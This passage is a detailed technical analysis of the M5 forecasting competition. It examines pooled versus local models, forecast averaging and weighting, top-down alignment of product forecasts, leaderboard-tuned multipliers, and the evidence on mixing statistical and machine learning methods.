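Makridakis and colleagues list pooling among the main findings of M5 and write that essentially all of the top 50 teams used it. They had descriptions of only 17 of those methods, so the claim goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Even if true, it does not show that pooling caused the gain, because nobody in the contest compared the winner's method with an otherwise identical one that used a separate model for each series.

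The organisers' benchmarks include two comparisons between local and pooled models of the same type.

| Level | Neural network, local | Neural network, pooled | Random forest, local | Random forest, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.960 | 1.062 |
| 5 Department | 0.972 | 0.996 | 1.012 | 1.108 |
| 9 Store and department | 1.026 | 0.997 | 1.057 | 1.089 |
| 10 Product | 1.084 | 1.063 | 1.085 | 1.078 |
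| 12 Product and store | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
| All levels | 0.977 | 0.961 | 1.010 | 1.065 |

Overall, pooling helped the neural network slightly and made the random forest worse, but it helped both at the three product levels. The pooled random forest lost its advantage when its forecasts were summed, as would be expected if its errors were more correlated across series than those of 30,490 separate forests.

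These comparisons are a poor test of the pooling that the leading teams used. The organisers trained each pooled benchmark on only three randomly chosen 14-day windows from each series, or about 91,000 examples in total. A local model could learn from every window in its series, typically more than 1,700 examples. Each pooled benchmark therefore used less than 1% of the data available to the local models combined. All four benchmarks also used one-day-ahead forecasts to cover the whole 28 days. Their scores on total sales are close to the 0.900 of Croston's method, which suggests that they captured little of the weekly cycle.

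Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024) made a closer comparison in *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, using LightGBM with the Tweedie loss throughout. Each of the 3,049 products has 14 series: one for the whole chain, three for the states and ten for the stores. They trained one model per series, then one per product, and finally one for all the products together. The models used about two months of past sales as inputs. The table gives the MASE (lower is better).

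| Forecasts scored | One model per series | One model per product | One model for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in one store | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| Product in one state | 0.968 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| Product in the whole chain | 1.330 | 1.160 | 0.773 |
| Product in the whole chain, as the sum of store forecasts | 1.519 | 0.869 | 0.799 |

Moderate pooling was best for individual stores, where the fully pooled model did worse than separate models. But when the store forecasts were added up, the fully pooled model was the most accurate, with about half the error of the separate models. This would have been a large advantage in M5, where the organisers added up the forecasts in every entry. The ranking for individual stores might differ under the M5 score, because MASE measures absolute errors, which on sparse series favour forecasts closer to zero than the mean.

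Wellens and colleagues tested wider pooling by replacing the winner's ten recursive store models with three state models, keeping the amount of training data per model the same. The state models were about 5% less accurate. They had no input that identified the store, so they could not learn that one store sells more at weekends than another. When they kept the structure of the trees but recalculated the predictions from each store's own data, accuracy returned to that of the store models, and training still took about 25% less time. So most of what the trees had learned was common to the stores in a state, but the models needed a way to distinguish between them.

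Earlier contests had results similar to M5's. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six Kaggle contests and found that averages of pooled models tended to beat single local models. That comparison varies both pooling and averaging, so it can't separate their effects.

Pooling probably improved the winning score, particularly by reducing the errors that remain when forecasts are added together, but by how much is unknown. The organisers attribute a notable part of the winner's lead over Croston's method to seasonal patterns and explanatory variables, and the rest to pooling and the non-linear models.

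### Why averaging reduces errors

When several forecasts are about equally accurate, their average is usually better than any one of them because some of their errors cancel. Suppose $m$ forecasts have unbiased errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding forecasts shrinks only the second term. With six forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is $0.8 + 0.2/6 = 0.833$ times that of a single forecast. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.833} = 0.913$ times as large, so the typical error falls by about 9%.

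| Correlation between errors | Reduction with 2 forecasts | With 6 forecasts | With 43 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 59% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2% | 2% |

If the errors are highly correlated, adding more models helps very little, and making the models more different works better. The winner did this by varying the groups of series and by mixing recursive with direct forecasts. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share. If all six forecasts for the soap are 0.1 units too high, their average will also be 0.1 units too high.

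For example, the local neural network benchmark scored 0.977 and the pooled one scored 0.961. Averaging their forecasts gave a score of 0.953, slightly better than either.

The organisers averaged the five entries that were best at one or more levels, which came from the teams that finished 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 28th. The average had an error of 0.510, against the winner's 0.520. Its error was 9% lower than the winner's on total sales, but less than 1% lower at each of the product levels. It beat the best individual team at six of the twelve levels. These results somewhat overstate how well averaging works, because the organisers chose the five entries by their scores on the test data.

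### When averaging makes forecasts worse

An average of forecasts can be less accurate than the best of them if the others are much worse. Bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu) scored 0.671 and bottom-up ARIMA 0.908. Their average scored 0.723, better than ARIMA but worse than exponential smoothing alone.

The variance formula for two unequal forecasts explains why. If their errors have standard deviations of 1 and $s$, the average has an error variance of

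$$\frac{1 + s^2 + 2\rho s}{4}$$

This is below 1, the variance of the better forecast, only if $s^2 + 2\rho s < 3$. On total sales, exponential smoothing scored 0.426 and ARIMA 0.829, so $s$ was about 1.95. Averaging would have helped only if the correlation had been below about −0.2, meaning that one method tended to forecast too much when the other forecast too little. The average scored 0.522, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 (counting any bias as part of the error). At level 12, the two methods were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.915 and 0.917, and their average beat both at 0.907.

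The organisers nevertheless state in their preprint that this average did better than the individual methods. It had a better average rank but not a better official score, and the same was true of the average of bottom-up and top-down forecasts.

### Equal weights and learned weights

Simple averages of forecasts often outperform complex weighting schemes, a pattern that Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, call the "forecast combination puzzle". When errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, so a forecast with half the error variance of another gets twice the weight. In practice, forecasters have to estimate these variances from limited data, and errors in the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

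*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* tests several schemes on the leading M5 entries at levels 1 to 9. It learns weights from the first 21 days of the test period and scores the combined forecasts on the last seven. The proposed method starts with weights based on past accuracy and reduces the weight of any forecast far from the others. The table compares its average RMSSE with those of a simple mean, weights from a regression of sales on the forecasts, and choosing the entry that had recently done best on each series.

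| Entries combined | Simple mean | Proposed weights | Regression weights | Best recent entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.430 | 0.381 |
| Top 10 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.396 |
| Top 15 | 0.351 | 0.335 | 0.935 | 0.397 |
| Top 20 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 2.314 | 0.390 |
| Top 50 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.788 | 0.387 |

The proposed weights improved on the simple mean by 2.3% to 6.2%. The regression did much worse because it had too little data. With 20 entries, it had to estimate 20 weights from 21 days of sales, so it could fit random variation almost perfectly, and its weights could take large positive and negative values. Choosing one entry per series was also worse than the simple mean in every case.

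M5 teams could not have used these weights, since they depend on three weeks of sales that were secret during the contest. A retailer could learn such weights from its own past forecasts. But the test covers only seven days, and a gain of a few percent over an equally weighted average might not persist in other weeks.

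## Adjusting product forecasts to fit forecasts of total sales

Matthias Anderer, who came second in M5, forecast total sales separately and then adjusted his product forecasts until their sum was close to the forecast total. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, scaled his product forecasts to fit recent sales of each department in each store. Of the five prizewinning methods, these two are the closest to what the phrase "aggregation and disaggregation" describes. The winner did not forecast total sales separately.

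### Two models with different information

Anderer and the statistician Feng Li describe the second-placed method in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*. It uses a neural network to forecast total sales from past sales alone, and LightGBM models to forecast sales of single products from everything except past sales.

The network is N-BEATS, a sequence of many blocks. Each block receives a window of past sales and produces a forecast for the next 28 days and an approximation of the window. The network subtracts the approximation from the window and passes the remainder to the next block, so later blocks model what the earlier ones did not capture. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

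Anderer used windows of 84, 140 and 196 days and trained three networks for each length, starting from different random weights. The forecast was the median of their outputs. Training used the 24 series in levels 1 to 5 and minimised sMAPE, the percentage error that breaks down on sparse series but causes few problems with totals. Anderer stopped training after ten rounds because the network began to overfit after about twelve.

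Anderer trained one LightGBM model per store to forecast product sales. The inputs were the product and its department, its price compared with its usual price, special events, SNAP days, the date, and the week the product first went on sale. Many of these inputs came from a public Kaggle notebook. Anderer and Li argue that prices, the time of year and events can influence sparse sales more than past sales do, and they found that models that didn't use past sales gave more stable results.

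The inputs included the year and month, so the trees could learn that sales had risen, but trees cannot extend a rise into the future. If the whole chain starts to sell more, all 30,490 forecasts can end up slightly too low. The N-BEATS forecast was meant to correct this.

### The alignment, step by step

LightGBM builds each new tree from the gradient of the loss, a number for each forecast that gives the direction and size of the correction it needs. For ordinary squared error, the gradient is $-2e_t$, where $e_t$ is actual sales minus the forecast. Anderer changed it to

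$$\text{gradient} = \begin{cases} -2e_t & \text{if } e_t < 0 \text{ (forecast too high)}\\ -2\lambda e_t & \text{if } e_t \ge 0 \text{ (forecast too low)}\end{cases}$$

The loss multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much forecasts that are too low count in training relative to forecasts that are too high. With $\lambda = 1$, both errors count equally. Values above 1 lead the model to forecast higher, and values below 1 lead it to forecast lower.

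The alignment then works as follows.

1. Choose a value of $\lambda$ and train the ten store models with it.
2. Forecast all 30,490 product-store series for 28 days and add up the forecasts for each day.
3. Measure the gap between these sums and the N-BEATS forecasts of total sales.
4. Repeat with other values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the smallest gap.

In symbols, the chosen value is

$$\arg\min_{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+28}\Big(\hat{Y}^{\text{top}}_t-\sum_{i}\hat{Y}_{i,t}(\lambda)\Big)^2}$$

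where $\hat{Y}^{\text{top}}_t$ is the N-BEATS forecast for day $t$ and $\hat{Y}_{i,t}(\lambda)$ is the forecast for series $i$. The formula contains no actual sales from the forecast period, so a forecaster can use it before those sales are known.

Anderer searched by hand between 0 and 2 and chose 0.95 for the test period. The final entry averaged the forecasts from five values (0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99) to make the product forecasts less erratic. Each of the ten stores had a separate LightGBM model for each value, for a total of 50 models.

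A single number can match the general level of the total but not its daily pattern. After alignment, the summed product forecasts averaged only 50 units a day below the N-BEATS forecast, but the typical gap on any one day was 1,286 units. (The paper calls these figures forecasting errors, but they change with the length of the N-BEATS training, so they must be gaps from the N-BEATS forecast, not from actual sales.) Anderer did not force the remaining gaps to zero. The entry's forecast of total sales was still the sum of its product forecasts, so the paper calls the method a variant of bottom-up.

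Published accounts differ on how many levels were used to adjust the product forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues write that Anderer used N-BEATS forecasts for the top five levels. Anderer and Li write that the adjustment used only the forecasts of total sales, and that the other four levels served as a cross-check. Their account is first-hand and agrees with the formula. Their reasons for using only the total were that the score gave the upper levels a lot of weight and that aligning with several levels would have needed much more computation.

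### Changing the loss and multiplying the forecasts

*Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) treats the loss function as part of training a model and adjustments to finished forecasts as a separate stage, postprocessing. By this division, Anderer's multiplier belongs to training and Lahoud's to postprocessing. The organisers obscure this difference by describing Anderer's multipliers as an external adjustment of finished forecasts.

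The two operations also give different numbers. Take the earlier example of a product that sells nothing on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and three units on one day. If a model gives it the same forecast $f$ every day, with $f$ between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest where the downward and upward corrections balance:

$$7f = \lambda\,[\,2(1-f) + (3-f)\,], \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{5\lambda}{7+3\lambda}$$

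The table compares this product with a steadier one that sells four units on half of all days and six on the other half.

| Method | Sparse product | Steady product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| Loss multiplier of 0.95 | 0.482 | 4.97 |
| Loss multiplier of 1.16 | 0.553 | 5.07 |
| Ordinary forecast times 0.95 | 0.475 | 4.75 |

A loss multiplier of 0.95 lowers the sparse product's forecast by 3.6% and the steady product's by 0.5%. Multiplying the finished forecasts by 0.95 lowers both by 5%. So Anderer's loss multiplier of 0.95 lowered forecasts more for products with irregular sales than for those with regular sales, and it did not lower the total by 5%.

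Multiplying finished forecasts is also much faster, because each new value of $\lambda$ requires retraining ten models. Anderer and Li do not compare the two approaches, so there is no evidence that the slower one is more accurate.

### Scaling as top-down forecasting

Suppose the product forecasts for a certain day sum to 2,500 units, but a separate forecast of total sales is 2,600. The simplest correction is to multiply every product forecast by 2,600 / 2,500, or 1.04. A forecast of 0.50 becomes 0.52.

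This is the same calculation as dividing the total among the products:

$$f_i \times \frac{T}{\sum_j f_j} = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\times T$$

On the left, the forecaster scales up a product forecast $f_i$. On the right, the forecaster takes the product's share of the summed forecasts, 0.50 / 2,500 or 0.02%, and multiplies it by the total forecast $T$. Scaling is therefore top-down forecasting in which the shares come from a model.

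Unlike the benchmarks' fixed shares, shares from a model can change in response to events such as price cuts. If a store cuts the price of a cheese next week, a LightGBM model that has learned how price cuts affect sales will raise the cheese's forecast, and so its share of the total.

### The fifth-placed method

Lahoud trained seven recursive LightGBM models, one per department, on inputs similar to the winner's. Makridakis and colleagues report that Lahoud then scaled the forecasts within each of the 70 store-department series so that their average over the test period equalled average sales in the previous 28 days.

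For example, suppose the first Household department of a Texas store sold an average of 600 units a day in those 28 days, and the forecasts for its products add up to an average of 570 units a day. Lahoud's rule multiplies each forecast by 600 / 570, or about 1.05, so a dish soap's forecast of 0.50 for one Saturday becomes 0.53. The ratios between the department's forecasts for different days and products stay the same.

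The benchmarks' top-down method forecast total sales with a model, then divided the total using recent sales. Lahoud instead set the overall level from recent sales and used a model to divide it. A 28-day period contains exactly four of each weekday, so the weekly cycle doesn't distort the average. The rule also cancels any drift in the average level of a recursive model's forecasts. However, the forecasts can't reflect real changes in a department's average sales from one month to the next, whether from growth, the season or a holiday.

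The organisers list "the beneficial effect of external adjustments" among M5's findings, but they give no score for either entry without its adjustment. They also say the value of such adjustments needs further investigation. In the M2 competition, forecasters who used outside knowledge to adjust statistical forecasts did not improve them.

### Magic numbers

Many other M5 teams multiplied their forecasts by constants, which Kaggle users called "magic numbers". Unlike Anderer and Lahoud, many participants chose the constant by trying several and comparing their scores on the public leaderboard.

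A multiplier that suits one month may not suit the next. cengc13 (2020), in *kaggle m5 accuracy final blog*, recalls that multipliers above 1 worked best on the public leaderboard, which scored the validation period, while multipliers below 1 worked best in the final scoring. If a team chose 1.03 because it gave the best public score, but the right multiplier for the test month was 0.98, its forecast of total sales would be about 5% too high, compared with 2% without the multiplier.

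btrotta avoided magic numbers and did not tune the models to the official score at all. The reason was that the score is noisy, especially for products with a short history. Two products with similar average sales can get very different weights because of random changes in their daily sales.

Hewamalage and colleagues measured how much such constants can matter. For each of the top 50 teams, they tried 500 constants between 0 and 2 on the team's forecasts and kept the one that gave the smallest error on the test sales. They then ranked the teams again and compared the new order with the old one using rank similarity, where 1 means that the order did not change and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

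| Error measure | Total sales (level 1) | Product-store series (level 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Official M5 measure | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| sMAPE | 0.64 | No ranking |

(At level 12, sMAPE's best constant of zero made all the forecasts identical.)

With the official measure, multiplying each team's forecasts by one well-chosen constant reshuffled the ranking on total sales but barely changed the ranking on product-store series (level 12). Errors on those series come mostly from the random ups and downs of individual products, which no common factor can remove. On total sales, much of the difference between teams came from whether their forecasts were too high or too low overall. Hewamalage and colleagues add that if the target were a single number, such as all sales in the 28 days, the right constant would make any team's forecast perfect.

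The experiment gives an upper limit because it used the test sales to choose the constants, which no team could have done during the contest. It still explains why corrections to the overall level attracted so much interest in a competition that gave three quarters of the weight to levels 1 to 9.

### The argument for alignment

The case for correcting product forecasts against a total rests on three claims:

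- A separate model forecasts total sales better than the sum of the product forecasts does.
- The product forecasts share a bias, so moving them all in the same direction corrects the sum.
- The correction does little harm to the forecasts of individual products.

If all three claims are true, alignment removes a large error from the upper-level forecasts with almost no downside. But any one of them can be false while the others are true, and the evidence from M5 supports some more strongly than others.

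### Is a separate forecast of the total more accurate?

Total sales are easier to forecast than the sales of one product in one store. This alone does not justify adjusting product forecasts to fit a separate forecast of the total, because errors also cancel when the product forecasts are added up.

Once product forecasts have been adjusted to match a separate forecast of total sales, their sum has the same bias as that forecast. If the sum of the product forecasts is 2% too low and the separate forecast is 3% too high, the adjustment replaces the smaller error with the larger one and carries it into the forecasts for every store, department and product.

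Anderer had little direct evidence on this point. With limited time and computing power, Anderer did not compare N-BEATS with other models of total sales and relied on scores that other entrants had posted on Kaggle. The N-BEATS forecast was also somewhat unstable. Training the model for twelve rounds instead of ten changed the average gap between its forecast and the summed product forecasts by about 356 units a day, seven times the 50-unit gap that remained after alignment.

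In the organisers' benchmarks, forecasting the total directly was more accurate than adding up product forecasts when the method was ARIMA, but less accurate when it was exponential smoothing, so they don't show which approach is better. Ma and Fildes provide a more useful test. They compared three pooled LightGBM methods over five successive 28-day periods, including the validation and test periods. Two of the methods, a recursive model and a direct model that didn't use recent sales, were bottom-up. The third, a middle-out method, forecast the 70 store-department series with a single model and divided each forecast among the products by their shares of the last four weeks' sales. The table gives each method's average score over the five periods.

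| Method | Total sales | Store and department | Product and store | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, recursive | 0.459 | 0.642 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| Bottom-up, direct | 0.420 | 0.646 | 0.851 | 0.608 |
| Middle-out, direct | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.855 | 0.563 |

The middle-out method forecast total sales more accurately than each of the bottom-up models in four of the five periods. The direct bottom-up model was more accurate than the middle-out method only in the official test period, and the recursive one only in the validation period. This is fairly good evidence that models of aggregated sales forecast the total more reliably in these data. However, the middle-out method used a different model from N-BEATS at a different level, so the result supports the general idea more than Anderer's particular choice.

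An accurate total is also not enough for a good overall score. Two of the top 50 teams, Daniela A (0.162) and belkasanek (0.184), did better than Anderer on total sales but finished 28th and 49th. They divided the total among the stores less accurately, scoring 0.483 and 0.538 for individual stores, compared with Anderer's 0.416.

### Do the product forecasts share a bias?

When product forecasts are wrong in the same direction, their errors add up in the total. Ma and Fildes point out that training a bottom-up model does not account for this. The training loss includes each product's errors but not the correlation between different products' errors.

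After the contest, Anderer and Li used the published sales to find the loss multiplier that would have given the best score in the validation period. It was 1.16, well above the 0.95 chosen for the test period. Product models trained with ordinary squared error therefore probably forecast too low as a group in the validation month, and raising all their forecasts together would have improved the overall score.

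This supports the claim that a shared bias exists, but it also means the bias changes within weeks. For the sparse product in the earlier example, a multiplier of 1.16 gives a forecast 15% higher than 0.95 does. A forecaster who found the best value for one month and kept it for the next would have added a new bias. Alignment avoids this by choosing a new value for each period, provided that the forecast of the total is accurate enough to identify the right one. Anderer and Li do not report which value N-BEATS would have selected for the validation month, so readers cannot tell whether it would have been close to 1.16.

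Alignment may have made little difference in the test month, since all five multipliers in the final entry were close to 1. Ma and Fildes's direct bottom-up model, which had no alignment, scored 0.188 on total sales in that month, almost the same as Anderer's 0.186, but it scored 0.565 in the validation month. The two scores suggest that models without recent sales needed a large correction in the validation month and hardly any in the test month, although Ma and Fildes built their model after the test sales were public.

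Only part of the bias was common to all products. After alignment, Anderer's product forecasts for California averaged 173 units a day above the N-BEATS forecast for the state, while those for Texas and Wisconsin averaged 106 and 179 units below. Those for California's third store were 247 units above. Matching the total forces the gaps between states to roughly cancel, and the N-BEATS state forecasts had errors of their own. Still, a single multiplier for the whole chain cannot raise Wisconsin's forecasts while lowering California's. Lahoud's method could, because it used 70 separate multipliers, but it took its targets from past sales rather than from a forecasting model.

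### What did the correction cost at the product levels?

Both teams did much better at the upper levels than at the product levels. The table gives their scores at selected levels, with their ranks among the top 50 teams.

| Level | Anderer | Rank | Lahoud | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.186 | 3 | 0.213 | 10 |
| 2 State | 0.294 | 1 | 0.324 | 8 |
| 4 Category | 0.246 | 1 | 0.272 | 5 |
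| 5 Department | 0.349 | 1 | 0.361 | 2 |
| 6 State and category | 0.381 | 1 | 0.416 | 12 |
| 9 Store and department | 0.594 | 8 | 0.595 | 9 |
| 10 Product | 1.023 | 48 | 0.995 | 37 |
| 11 Product and state | 0.964 | 49 | 0.950 | 35 |
| 12 Product and store | 0.907 | 48 | 0.897 | 32 |

At level 10, Anderer's entry scored slightly worse than ES_bu, which scored 1.012. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* describes an entry whose methods did not use the hierarchy. That entry scored 0.963 at level 10 and 0.312 on total sales, and finished 21st.

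Aligning the product forecasts adds far too little error to explain why Anderer's error was 6% higher than the winner's at level 10 and 3% higher at level 12. Lowering the sparse product's forecast from 0.500 to 0.482 raises its average squared error from 0.85 to 0.8503, and even a shift to 0.553 raises it only to 0.853. Anderer and Li nonetheless present the weak product forecasts as an acceptable trade-off for accuracy at higher levels of the hierarchy.

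The lack of past sales is a more likely cause. A model can learn a product's usual sales from its identity, price and release date, but without recent sales data it cannot adjust its forecast if they halved last month. Such errors tend to affect a product in all ten stores, which would explain why the gap was widest at level 10. But the lack of past sales may not be the full explanation, because Ma and Fildes's direct model also didn't use recent sales and scored 0.872 at level 12.

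Rounding may also have hurt the entry. Kolassa blames whole-number forecasts for its poor record on individual series, where it beat ES_bu only 6.7% of the time. If a forecaster rounds the sparse product's forecast of 0.5 to either 0 or 1, the average squared error rises from 0.85 to 1.10, a far larger increase than alignment causes.

The 6.7% figure is hard to reconcile with another analysis of the same contest. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams and ES_bu on every series and averaged the ranks. All 51 averages fell roughly between 22 and 30, and Anderer's was only a little worse than that of ES_bu. An entry that was less accurate than ES_bu on more than nine series out of ten would normally have a much worse average rank. The two analyses may have used different versions of the file, in which case rounding might not have affected the official score at all.

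## What the results say about mixing statistical and machine learning models

The top two methods in M4, the 2018 contest, both mixed statistical time-series models with machine learning, whereas the top five in M5 used machine learning alone. M5 did not test whether hybrid methods have fallen behind, because only three of the top 50 entries had a statistical component and nobody compared any of them with the same method without it. On individual products, statistical models came close to the leading entries and sometimes beat them.

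### Four things that forecasters call combining

Suppose exponential smoothing forecasts sales of 0.4 units of a cheese each day for the next four weeks, and LightGBM forecasts 0.6. A forecaster can combine the two models in at least four ways.

- **Averaging finished forecasts.** The forecaster runs both models and takes the mean, 0.5 units.
- **Choosing one model per series.** The forecaster checks which model did better on past sales of the cheese and keeps only that one. Another product may get the other model.
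- **Feeding one model's output to another.** LightGBM receives the 0.4 as an input, next to the price and the weekday. It may learn that exponential smoothing forecasts too little in weeks with a price cut.
- **Building both into one model.** A single training run fits the smoothing formula and the machine learning part together.

Averaging works best when the two forecasts are about equally accurate and make different errors. Choosing one model requires enough data to tell which is better, and sparse series rarely provide it. Suppose one model forecasts that a cheese will sell 0.4 units a day, another forecasts 0.6, and the true average is 0.45. The forecast of 0.4 is better, but over 28 days the forecast of 0.6 will have the smaller squared error if the cheese sells more than 14 units. Expected sales are 12.6 units. If the 28-day total has a standard deviation of about 5 units, it will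 exceed 14 about a third of the time, and the forecaster will choose the worse model.

The success of averaging in M5 is not evidence for hybrids, which combine statistical time-series models with machine learning models. The winner averaged six forecasts, but all six came from LightGBM. Anderer's second-place entry tuned LightGBM, which uses decision trees, against N-BEATS, a neural network, but both are machine learning methods.

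### How M4's hybrids worked

Slawek Smyl won M4 with a model that combined exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. The smoothing formulas estimated a level and seasonal pattern for each series separately. The network, trained on many series, forecast what remained after removing the level and seasonal pattern. If a monthly series has a level of 200 and is usually 30% higher in December, and the network forecasts growth of 2%, the December forecast is 200 × 1.02 × 1.3, or about 265.

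Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second. They forecast every series with several standard statistical methods and used XGBoost, a library similar to LightGBM, only to set the weights for averaging those forecasts. If two methods forecast 100 and 120, and XGBoost gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the final forecast is 106.

These methods are not easy to classify. Makridakis and colleagues call them machine learning methods in one passage of their M5 preprint and hybrids in another, while Bojer counts them as machine learning. The number of contests credited to machine learning therefore depends on how such methods are classified.

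The hybrids' advantage in M4 was also modest. The preprint notes that a simple median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as either hybrid. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) calls M4 a "debatable exception" to the older finding that simple methods do as well as complex ones.

The data changed between the two contests as well. Most M4 series were unrelated, came from different fields and covered different dates, and teams had no explanatory variables. They therefore had good reason to estimate each series' level and seasonal pattern separately. The M5 series all covered the same stores and calendar, so a pooled model could learn much more from one series about another. The move from hybrids to pure machine learning may owe as much to the change in data as to progress in methods.

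### The mixed entries in M5's top 50

The organisers' descriptions of the leading entries include three with a statistical part.

| Rank | Team | How it mixed the models | Total sales | Product and store | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | N60610 | Chose LightGBM or a Kalman filter for each series | 0.195 | 0.900 | 0.552 |
| 17 | MonashSL_STU | Averaged LightGBM and a pooled regression | 0.247 | 0.892 | 0.552 |
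| 36 | Astral | Added boosted trees to a model resembling Prophet | 0.299 | 0.896 | 0.568 |
| 1 | YJ_STU | None (LightGBM only) | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

A Kalman filter is a statistical procedure that keeps a running estimate of a quantity and of how uncertain that estimate is. In its simplest form, it updates the estimated level of sales like this:

$$\text{new level} = \text{old level} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(\text{today's sales} - \text{old level})$$

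Here $P$ is the variance of the error in the old level, and $R$ is the variance of the random variation in one day's sales. If $P$ is 0.05 and $R$ is 0.45, the fraction is 0.1. If a product's estimated level is 0.5 and it sells 2 units today, its new level is 0.65. With a constant fraction, this is simple exponential smoothing. The filter instead varies the fraction, giving new sales more weight when the current estimate is uncertain, for example just after a product's launch.

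MonashSL_STU gave equal weight to LightGBM and a pooled regression, which is a single weighted sum of the inputs fitted to many series at once. Regression is a classical statistical technique, but some forecasters would not count this entry as a hybrid because a pooled regression learns across series, as LightGBM does.

Prophet is forecasting software that models a series as the sum of a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. Astral used a similar structure together with XGBoost and LightGBM.

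All three entries were 6% to 9% less accurate than the winner overall. Entries without statistical parts had similar scores, so this does not show that those parts did any harm. Nodalpoints, for example, came 21st with 0.557 using only LightGBM and neural networks. N60610 forecast total sales slightly better than the winner did. The Kalman filter's contribution cannot be determined from the organisers' account, which does not give the score of N60610's LightGBM forecasts alone.

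### A better-documented mixture of two machine learning methods

Nodalpoints did publish scores for the parts of its entry. As *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* explains, the team combined its models with a weighted geometric average, in which LightGBM had three quarters of the weight for all but the last day. (The equally weighted geometric average of 0.4 and 0.6 is the square root of 0.24, or 0.49.)

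| Forecasts | Validation month | Month before | A year earlier | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, one model per store | 0.474 | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| Neural networks written in Keras | 0.715 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Blend of all the team's models | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.598 | 0.549 |

The blend of LightGBM and neural networks was less accurate than LightGBM alone in the validation month, but more accurate in the other two periods and on average. The neural networks were clearly less accurate than LightGBM on average, but they still improved the result because they did well in a month when LightGBM did badly. The team chose the weights using these same three periods, which makes the blend look better than it otherwise would, although its score in the official test (0.557) was close to its average over the three periods. A statistical model could help LightGBM in the same way if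 it did badly in different months, but the team did not include one in this blend.

The team did find a use for exponential smoothing two hours before the deadline. They applied this statistical method to the finished forecasts of their machine learning models, smoothing from one day to the next with a weight of 0.96 on each new day's forecast. They used it only in the Uncertainty contest. According to the paper, it would have raised their entry in the Accuracy contest by three places. Judging by the scores of the teams at those ranks, it would have improved WRMSSE by only 0.002 to 0.005.

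### The organisers' case for machine learning

Makridakis and colleagues conclude that M5 was the first M competition in which all the top methods were "pure" machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark. This is correct for the five prizewinners.

The preprint also extends the claim to the whole top 50, but its own descriptions of N60610 and Astral contradict this. Besides the prizewinners' methods, the organisers had descriptions of only 12, three of which had a statistical part. They had no descriptions of the remaining 33, so there is no basis for saying that none of those were mixed. The share of mixed methods among them may differ from a quarter, because teams that volunteer a description may not be typical.

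Even if every entry in the top 50 had used machine learning, that would be weak evidence that it forecasts better than statistical methods, unless the other teams' methods were also known. The organisers had no information on most teams' methods. They assumed that most teams were familiar with machine learning, based on what Kaggle users are generally like. If 2% of all entries used statistical methods and were as good as the rest, only one would be expected in the top 50.

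Most teams failed to beat ES_bu, and many of them presumably used machine learning too. Bojer points out that the same algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some entries and lost to them in others. The difference must come from something else, such as the inputs, the loss function or the way a team tested its models.

The statistical methods in the comparison also received less effort. The winner built and tested 220 models, but nobody spent months improving a statistical method on the same accuracy measure.

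Bojer recommends ablation testing, which means removing or replacing one component of a method at a time and measuring how accuracy changes. For an entry like N60610's, a researcher would score LightGBM alone, the Kalman filter alone, an equal average of the two, and choosing between them for each series. All four tests would use the same data and forecast periods.

Alroomi and colleagues asked forecasting experts why machine learning won. They invited 73 people to take a survey, received 17 responses, and interviewed seven experts. The data set was the most common explanation in the written answers, making up 60% of the keywords counted. But respondents were divided when asked directly whether this particular data set explained machine learning's success. With so few responses, the survey mainly shows that specialists had not settled the question.

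### How much of the gap came from extra information

The winning method used data on prices, holidays and SNAP days, and ES_bu did not. The organisers ran top-down exponential smoothing and top-down ARIMA benchmarks with and without two explanatory variables, one for SNAP days and one for special events, which gives a rough idea of how much such data helps.

| Level | Exponential smoothing | With the two variables | ARIMA | With the two variables | Winner |
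|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.615 | 0.374 | 0.199 |
| 3 Store | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.638 | 0.400 |
| 4 Category | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.656 | 0.459 | 0.277 |
| 9 Store and department | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.856 | 0.787 | 0.573 |
| 12 Product and store | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| All levels | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.520 |

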